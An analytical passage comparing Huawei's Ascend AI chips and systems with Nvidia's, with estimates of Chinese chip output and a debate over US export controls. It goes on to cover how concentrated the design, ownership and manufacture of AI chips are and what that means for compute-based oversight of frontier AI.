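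For decode, the 950DT compares better with Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI assumes that it sells for about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for $40,000. At those prices, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides more than three times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

### 384 Huawei chips against 72 Nvidia GPUs

Huawei's answer to weaker chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910C chips across 16 racks, partly with optical cables. The closest Nvidia system from the same period is the GB200 NVL72 rack:

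| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits, petaFLOP/s | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory, terabytes | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Bandwidth between chips, each way, terabytes a second per chip | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

The power figures are estimates that SemiAnalysis published in April 2025. Huawei's system is faster at 16-bit arithmetic and has far more memory, but it uses 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, the speed of Nvidia's rack doubles to 360 petaFLOP/s, making it faster than Huawei's system.

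Huang told Patel that China can make up for this with cheap energy, by running four or ten times as many chips. He is right about cost. Matching the Nvidia rack's 72 GPUs at 16 bits takes about 230 Huawei chips and an extra 190 kilowatts of power. The extra electricity costs about $100,000 a year at six cents a kilowatt-hour, while the 72 Nvidia GPUs cost $2.9 million at $40,000 each. But Huawei can't make enough chips to replace each Nvidia GPU with about three of its own.

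Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to Huxiu. Its next systems are much larger, with up to 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950 and 15,488 in the Atlas 960. In the CloudMatrix, as in Nvidia's rack, all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips. The Atlas 950 instead links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in total. Data going between groups shares links that can become congested. This could work well for a mixture-of-experts model if the software keeps most of the traffic local, but Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well this works.

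### CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA

Developers program Ascend chips through CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018 and made open-source in August 2025. Epoch AI judges CANN to be years behind CUDA.

The chip itself caused part of the difficulty. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a whole row of numbers, which uses silicon efficiently but doesn't suit programs written for a GPU's separate threads. Huawei added circuits to the 950 that support Nvidia-style threads, although they took up scarce space on a processor it was making smaller. Like Google, Huawei started with a more specialised chip and has made it more general to attract other people's software.

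The Chinese lab DeepSeek recently released libraries that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, says Nvidia's CUDA software matters less to leading labs than it did two years ago (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). HiSilicon benefits if people believe this, but Anthropic's use of three kinds of chip also supports the claim.

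Chinese labs may also help CANN improve faster than its record suggests. They are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to find and report CANN's bottlenecks, and they publish more about their models than American labs do. Nvidia built much of CUDA's lead by working with demanding customers in this way.

### Which models have run on Ascend

Huawei's own researchers have given the most detailed accounts of training on Ascend. In 2025 they trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 Ascend chips. They had to change the design of its layers to stop sudden jumps in the training error, though such jumps can happen with deep models on any chip. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which ran at 30% of their peak speed, a respectable figure for such a model. These runs show that large-scale training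 on Ascend is possible, at least for Huawei.

Other developers have had more trouble. The speech-recognition company iFlytek said in 2025 that Ascend chips had at first been only about 20% as efficient as Nvidia's at training its reasoning model, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80%. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Zhipu, a Beijing lab also known as Z.ai, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Ascend, but that model is much smaller than DeepSeek's models.

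As of September 2026, leading Chinese labs still trained their models mostly on Nvidia's chips but increasingly ran them on domestic ones (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)). This split fits the hardware, because a failure in one part of a training run can hold up thousands of chips, whereas inference is easier to divide among many small groups. Huawei's Ascend chips also come closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in calculation speed.

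DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Together, the chips would match about 80,000 H100s in calculation speed and about 190,000 in memory bandwidth.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It worked out the 2026 figure from the memory available for each type. The last column converts its numbers into H100-equivalents:

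| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggling | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with an estimated 23 million for Nvidia. DeepSeek's order alone would take half of the year's 950DTs.

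About 43% of the total depends on foreign memory that Huawei either stockpiled before the US restricted it in December 2024 or obtained by smuggling. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls it highly speculative. However, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei makes only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia, so only a very large error would change the conclusion that it makes far less.

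Huawei's customers also report shortages. The 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, while Huxiu cites price quotes 20% to 50% higher than two months earlier.

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is Huawei's most important Chinese competitor. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate the country's AI servers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so including the others would raise the total to only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The other companies also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory. Cambricon matters more for software. Its chips have their own programming tools, so Chinese developers who leave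 CUDA are not all moving to one new platform.

### Do the controls strengthen a rival?

In April 2026 Huang argued with Patel about whether Nvidia should sell chips to China. Huang said export controls had pushed Chinese developers, who he thinks are half of the world's total, into building for domestic chips. He said China's open models would then run best on those chips, and as the models spread to India, the Middle East and Africa, the Chinese platform would become the standard there. He said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the US if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first.

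Patel objected that computing power is an input to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and had held it back while companies fixed them. If a Chinese lab with more chips had built such a model first, he said, nobody would have had that time. He added that more chips would let an attacker run a million copies of the model instead of a thousand. He doubted that Huawei could replace the missing Nvidia chips, because its manufacturing was less advanced.

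The production figures support Patel's position. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in a year, "way more than Anthropic has", but Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000. Anthropic has ordered a million TPUs, each of which Epoch AI counts as 2.3 H100s. That order equals about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times Huawei's entire output for 2026. Huang also said the US had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that China already has plenty.

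Huang's claim that manufacturing isn't everything is better supported. SMIC's process puts Huawei at a twofold disadvantage in transistor density, but Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950 at 4 bits. The rest of the gap comes from Nvidia's larger pieces of silicon, better circuits and higher power. Huawei can work on all of these, but Nvidia is improving them too, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei plans to get around its density limit by stacking layers of circuits, but it doesn't plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030.

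Patel also asked how Nvidia could beat Huawei in an open market if its chips were so easy to replace that withholding them made no difference. Huang answered that customers without a better choice take the one they have. That explains why they buy from Huawei, but not how they would get as much computing power. Huawei is selling everything it can make, so for now it can't replace the H200s that Nvidia doesn't sell to China. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so 100,000 H200s would add computing power equal to about 11% of Huawei's output for the year.

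Huang's claim that the controls helped Huawei win customers has good support. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China by Huawei's own count. He also says customers accept slower chips because nobody abroad can cut off the supply. Nvidia warned investors in August that its absence was helping competitors gain customers and developers. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet about 86% of the country's demand by 2030.

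Nobody can know how much of this would have happened without the export controls. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H200 even after Washington allowed them. Patel pointed out that Tesla's and Apple's large sales in China didn't prevent strong Chinese competitors from emerging. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than cars. If Huang is right, developers who have moved to Ascend will also find it hard to leave, so lifting the controls now would win back less of the market than Nvidia would have kept if they had never been imposed.

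The evidence so far is against Huang's forecast about standards abroad. Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September the company put off its global expansion because it couldn't meet demand in China. It still sells to a few foreign customers. Chinese models have spread abroad much faster than Chinese chips, and they still run on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's new libraries make it easier to support both platforms, so a model written for Ascend won't necessarily run badly on a GPU. Huang's scenario could only happen if Huawei had chips to spare, which looks unlikely before the end of the decade given its memory supply.

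The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but notes that Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Xu said in September that Chinese labs couldn't yet perceive the risks that American labs were reporting, and should therefore build faster (Stan, *‘Speed up their pace’*, 2026). This suggests that he thinks their models are less capable, though he also sells the chips they would need to speed up. Huang proposed that the two countries discuss what AI should not be used for. In September, the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

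### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of technology for designing AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon side by side or in stacks. Huawei relies on such designs to make up for SMIC's less advanced manufacturing process. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Exporters must register certain transfers in advance until the final rules take effect.

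The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This exemption should cover the published parts of CANN and most of DeepSeek's models. The draft also does not cover access to models over the internet. Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would get simpler licensing.

If the final rules keep these terms, a customer in Malaysia could find it easier to rent Ascend capacity from a Huawei-run data centre than to obtain the technology to build and run its own cluster. Google offered TPUs to outsiders in much the same way for years, and few developers wrote software for them first. Huang attributes much of Nvidia's reach to letting anyone buy and operate its systems, and Beijing's draft could make it harder for Huawei to offer the same.

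## Who controls frontier AI capability

Huawei's customers accept slower chips partly because nobody abroad can cut off the supply. Labs outside China also have to consider who could withhold their computing power, and several companies usually can. Google and Broadcom designed the TPUs that run Claude in Google's cloud, TSMC made them, Google owns them, and Anthropic decides what runs on them. Nvidia designed the GPUs that run Claude at SpaceXAI, but SpaceXAI owns them and competes with Anthropic.

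A chip designer can refuse to sell its next chip, a factory can give production slots to another customer, and an owner of chips can end a rental. The lab that has the model decides who may use it.

### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from company revenue and average prices. Nvidia's share of all capacity sold, measured in H100-equivalents, fell from 100% in early 2022 to 65% in late 2025, when Google's TPUs had 18%. The 100% is partly an artefact, because Epoch AI counts TPUs only from 2023, though Google had used them since 2015, and other designers' chips only from 2024. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

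Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, of which almost 4 million were TPUs. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI bases its estimates on Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, not the lab's that uses them.

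Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership figures because the data were not final. The shares may already have changed a good deal, because Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, 23 million H100-equivalents, is larger than the world's stock at the end of 2025, which was about 20 million.

### How concentrated each kind of control is

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares. The result, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five companies of equal size. US merger guidelines have treated markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023.

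The designers' shares below come from sales in the last quarter of 2025, as listed by the data site Voronoi. The owners' shares are for the stock of chips at the end of that quarter:

| Designer | Share | Squared | Owner | Share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.5% | 4,290 | Google | 25% | 625 |
| Google | 21.6% | 467 | Microsoft | 17% | 289 |
| AMD | 5.0% | 25 | Amazon | 12% | 144 |
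| Amazon | 4.9% | 24 | Meta | 11% | 121 |
| Huawei | 2.9% | 9 | Oracle | 6% | 36 |
| | | | All others | 29% | About 50 |
| **Index** | | **About 4,800** | | | **About 1,270** |

The shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle roughly divide the 35% that remains after Google and Meta, based on how many Nvidia chips each seems to buy. Any other division that keeps Google in first place gives an index between about 1,150 and 1,500. The index for chip designers is about 4,650 if it is calculated from the stock of chips instead of one quarter's sales.

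Chip design is about as concentrated as a market with two equal companies, while chip ownership is about as concentrated as a market with eight. Ownership is less concentrated because Nvidia sells to many customers. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, its largest customer, accounted for about 21% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and Meta for about 13%. Google is the main exception because it designs TPUs and owned nearly all of them.

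Manufacturing is far more concentrated than either. According to Epoch AI, TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. That share implies a concentration index of at least 8,100.

Few of the leading labs own most of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five of them were using at the end of 2025:

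| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI may have used the most compute of any lab while owning very little. Google owned about three times as much as its lab used, because it also needs chips for search and advertising and rents many to other companies. The index for these five labs alone is about 2,200, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that together they probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips.

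OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI computing capacity could rise quickly. If they had 20% and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 41% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their capacity could hardly grow faster than chip production.

### The forecast that Google will build more chips than Nvidia sells

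In July 2026 the Taiwanese financial group Fubon forecast that Google would deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs in 2028. It expected Nvidia's data-centre GPU shipments to rise from 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028. TechSpot, which labels the forecast a rumour, reports that Google would need more than twice as much manufacturing capacity as in 2027. Each TPU is supposed to contain four large pieces of silicon.

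Fubon doubts that TSMC alone could make so many TPUs. Google has reportedly reserved capacity at Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). That would cover only a fifth to a quarter of Fubon's total, so TSMC or another company would have to package at least 9 million.

Other forecasts are much lower. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Emerges as Nvidia’s Biggest Threat in a $900B AI-Chip Race* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 7 million TPUs in 2028. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* forecasts nearly 5 million, but this covers only two eighth-generation models, so other TPUs would add to that total.

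Even if Fubon is right, chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. Nobody has published a comparison of the ninth-generation TPU with Nvidia's chips of the same period. If each TPU were half as fast as an Nvidia GPU, 15 million of them would equal 7.5 million GPUs, or 60% of Nvidia's output. Shilov (2026) adds in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* that Google making more chips would not necessarily be a problem for Nvidia. Nvidia's shipments would still grow by half in Fubon's forecast.

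Google also wouldn't keep all these chips. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic is buying more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to those it rents.

### The factories, memory and power that all chips share

GPUs and specialised chips compete for the same supplies. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor output, according to Epoch AI. TSMC could have made more AI processors by taking capacity from phones and PCs, but there was not enough memory or packaging to turn them into finished accelerators.

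In 2026 processor manufacturing became a limit too. SemiAnalysis reports that all the main families of AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. It estimated that AI would take 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, figures Patel cited in his interview with Huang. At a 60% share, TSMC could make two-thirds more AI processors by turning away every other customer, but at 86% it could make only 16% more, and further growth would need new factories or a newer process.

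Packaging capacity is growing, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI's figures imply that it rose from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a year later and should reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026. But James reported in June that TSMC had sold all its packaging capacity through 2027. Huang said in April that the shortage had eased, though he may have been speaking as a customer who had already reserved what he needed.

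Memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of it. Google used to get its memory through Broadcom, which adds 15–20% to the price, but Counterpoint Research says Google will buy it directly for one of its new TPUs. A markup of that size would add about $400 to $600 to the $2,900 of memory in a Blackwell GPU.

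Every accelerator also needs electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold so far would draw more than 10 gigawatts, twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double the demand. Huang thinks energy shortages will take longer to fix than chip shortages. If he is right, access to electricity will increasingly determine who can expand, and labs will favour whichever chip delivers the most computation per watt.

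### Why a better chip is not enough

If a start-up designs an accelerator twice as fast as its competitors' but gets 1% of the world's packaging capacity, it will supply about 2% of the new computing power, assuming each chip needs the same amount of packaging. To match Nvidia, which has 60% of the capacity, the start-up's chip would have to be 60 times as fast as Nvidia's.

The start-up can't easily buy a larger share. In April Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments at almost $100 billion and cited a SemiAnalysis report that they would reach $250 billion. By October they were $390 billion. Huang says suppliers build factories on his word because they know Nvidia can sell what they make. A start-up with no customers can't give suppliers that assurance, however good its chip is.

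A shortage of TPUs forced even Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia's GPUs, according to an industry analyst cited by Epoch AI. This suggests that some of Nvidia's sales depend on its reserved supply and would shrink if competitors could make more chips.

Cerebras avoids the problem with a chip that needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor TSMC's advanced packaging. Google is turning to Intel as a second packaging supplier, but a package designed for Intel's method doesn't work with TSMC's, so Google has to choose between them long before production.

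### How chip suppliers finance their customers

Nvidia also secures demand by helping customers pay. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI and its guarantees for the Ohio data centre are the largest known examples, but it has also backed smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave, the largest of these, had 850 megawatts of data centres running around the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had promised to pay, until April 2032, for any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026.

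Nvidia's promise to rent a cloud company's unused GPUs works like a discount. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $1 billion to buy GPUs. Its lender will worry that the company may not find enough customers to repay the loan. If Nvidia agrees to rent any unused GPUs, the lender can count on some income and may charge 9% interest instead of 12%, which would save the company $30 million a year.

Without this practice, the hyperscalers would probably own even more of the world's chips. But it also makes the smaller clouds depend on Nvidia, since few of them could get the same help to buy another company's chips.

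The guarantees also add to Nvidia's risk. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time. The $250 billion of guarantees that press reports mentioned in July would equal more than two quarters of its current revenue.

OpenAI still deals with several of Nvidia's competitors despite Nvidia's financing. Google, Amazon and Broadcom have tied their financing of Anthropic more closely to their own chips.

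The US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Some agreements required the lab to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers and for other developers to get computing power. They also noted that the investors could learn sensitive details about the labs' technology.

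### Why regulators pay attention to chips

Chips are the most obvious of the few physical things that governments can inspect to oversee frontier AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms: large data centres are hard to hide, their owners can deny access, officials can count the chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments can use these properties to see who is training large models, direct capacity towards some uses, or enforce rules by cutting off violators. The paper also warns that such powers could threaten privacy and give too much control to whoever holds them.

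The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed does about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 5,000 of them would reach the threshold in a month. Watching the five largest chip owners would reveal most frontier training runs, but many smaller developers could cross the threshold without using those owners' chips, because 5,000 H100s are only 0.025% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

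How well this kind of oversight works will depend on whether Nvidia's GPUs stay dominant, the hyperscalers' own chips take over, or several designers sell chips to anyone.

### If GPUs stay dominant

Nvidia would have the most power to refuse supply, or at least to make a customer wait. In 2024 Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, told *The Wall Street Journal* that customers feared longer delivery times if Nvidia found out they were buying elsewhere. Ross had a commercial interest in making that claim, since he was competing with Nvidia at the time. He now works for Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has told investors that the company allocates its chips fairly.

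Nvidia would also set prices, as it largely does today. However, a new lab could rent the same GPU from dozens of clouds and hire engineers who already know how to program it. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by an investment firm, finds that Nvidia is still the default in open AI research papers. Of the three outcomes, this one would make it easiest for a new lab without a large partner to enter the market.

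Regulators could reach most of the market through one designer, Nvidia, for example by persuading or compelling it to make every new chip report its location. Tracking chips after their sale would be harder, because GPUs pass through server makers, small clouds and resellers, any of which can resell them to someone who can use them. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimated that smugglers took more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100s and H100s to China in 2024, though they were very unsure of the number.

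### If the hyperscalers' own chips dominate

In this outcome, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design the chips, own them and rent out only what they choose. All four have their own AI labs, so they could give those labs priority and turn away competitors. A new lab would have to rent chips from one of these companies and port its software to them.

The owner would have a cost advantage too. In the September benchmark, Ironwood was 19% cheaper than Nvidia's B200 at an outside buyer's cost, and would have been 31% cheaper at Google's own cost. A lab that could buy only the GPU would pay 44% more per token than Google, while one that could buy TPUs would pay only about 17% more. How competing labs fare depends largely on whether the hyperscalers are willing to sell them their chips.

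So far, Google has been very willing to sell its chips to a rival. Kan and colleagues describe its cloud business and its AI lab competing for chips, and conclude that the cloud business won. They predicted in August that Google would never again have a leading model. But two months later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google can evidently sell many of its chips to a rival and still have a leading model, which makes it more likely to keep selling.

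A chip owner can stop renting to a lab when their contract ends. Labs would have little protection in a shortage, and Epoch AI's May 2026 market review found that GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year. SpaceXAI can end Anthropic's contract for Nvidia GPUs on 90 days' notice, so a lab's risk of losing access depends as much on who owns the chips as on who designed them.

Regulators would find it easy to locate specialised chips that never leave their designer's data centres. These chips are also difficult to smuggle, and few buyers could use them without the designer's software and networking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of very large users, verify their identity and cut off those that break the rules.

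Oversight through cloud companies would work less well when the largest user is the company's own lab. Officials can ask to see an outside customer's contract and bills, but when Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, only Google has the records. Regulators would need independent inspectors or reporting duties, and they would have to learn to measure computing on several chip designs whose details are partly secret.

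### If several chips are sold openly

If Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia all sold chips to anyone, and software made it easy to switch between them, no designer could shut out a lab by refusing to sell. Margins would fall as buyers compared prices, and a lab that doesn't design its own chips could pay nearly as little for them as Google does. Google's sales to Anthropic, its agreement with Oracle, and Amazon's plans to sell Trainium outside its own cloud are steps in this direction.

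TSMC and the memory makers would gain the most bargaining power. If four designers wanted the same production slots, TSMC could choose among them and raise its price, and some of what Nvidia now earns would go to its suppliers. Adding designers would not increase the supply of chips until someone built more factories. New labs would still need to reserve capacity years ahead or rent from a company that had done so.

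Small companies that couldn't afford to port their software would still, in effect, choose between Nvidia and whichever rival had the best free software.

Tracking would be hardest in this outcome, because regulators would have to follow many designs through many owners. They could start with the score already used for every kind of chip under US export rules, though that score has limits. Regulators who wanted to keep one simple point of control would probably look to TSMC, which would still make most of the chips.

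### Do custom chips spread power or concentrate it?

The argument that specialised chips spread power is based on who designs them. Nvidia's share of sales has fallen, and labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI can bargain with several suppliers. A company with 65% of sales has less control over access to chips than one with 90%.

Some argue that custom chips concentrate power in the companies that own them, because only the largest can afford the design and a poor first generation, and they can then run their own models more cheaply than anyone else. Analysts quoted in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) warn that concentrating so much capacity in a few companies could determine the pace of AI's development. The five hyperscalers' share of ownership rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, while custom chips were spreading.

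But custom chips explain only a small part of the hyperscalers' lead, which comes mainly from their ability to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Without TPUs, the five companies' share would fall from 71% of all capacity to about 65% of what remained. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle bought most of their computing power from Nvidia. TPUs do explain Google's position among the five, because its share would fall from 25% to about 9% without them.

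In the latest sales, however, Nvidia's revenue is shifting towards customers outside the largest clouds, partly with Nvidia's financial help. If that continues, GPUs will spread ownership more widely than custom chips do, but they will also increase dependence on one designer.

Competition authorities have focused mostly on Nvidia. In June 2024 the French authority expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. That September Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena and said it won on merit. A year later, during a trade dispute with the United States, China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox.

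Authorities have found it harder to act on the ties between AI labs and cloud providers. In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate Google's partnership with Anthropic as a merger, because Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic's policy. Google has since agreed to invest up to $30 billion more, and Anthropic has committed to buying far more TPUs.

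Merger control also doesn't apply to a company that designs a chip for its own data centres, because it isn't buying another company. An authority could act only if it showed that the company had abused a dominant position, for example by refusing to rent chips to a competing lab. Google has a quarter of the world's capacity, which is probably too small a share for most courts to consider it dominant.
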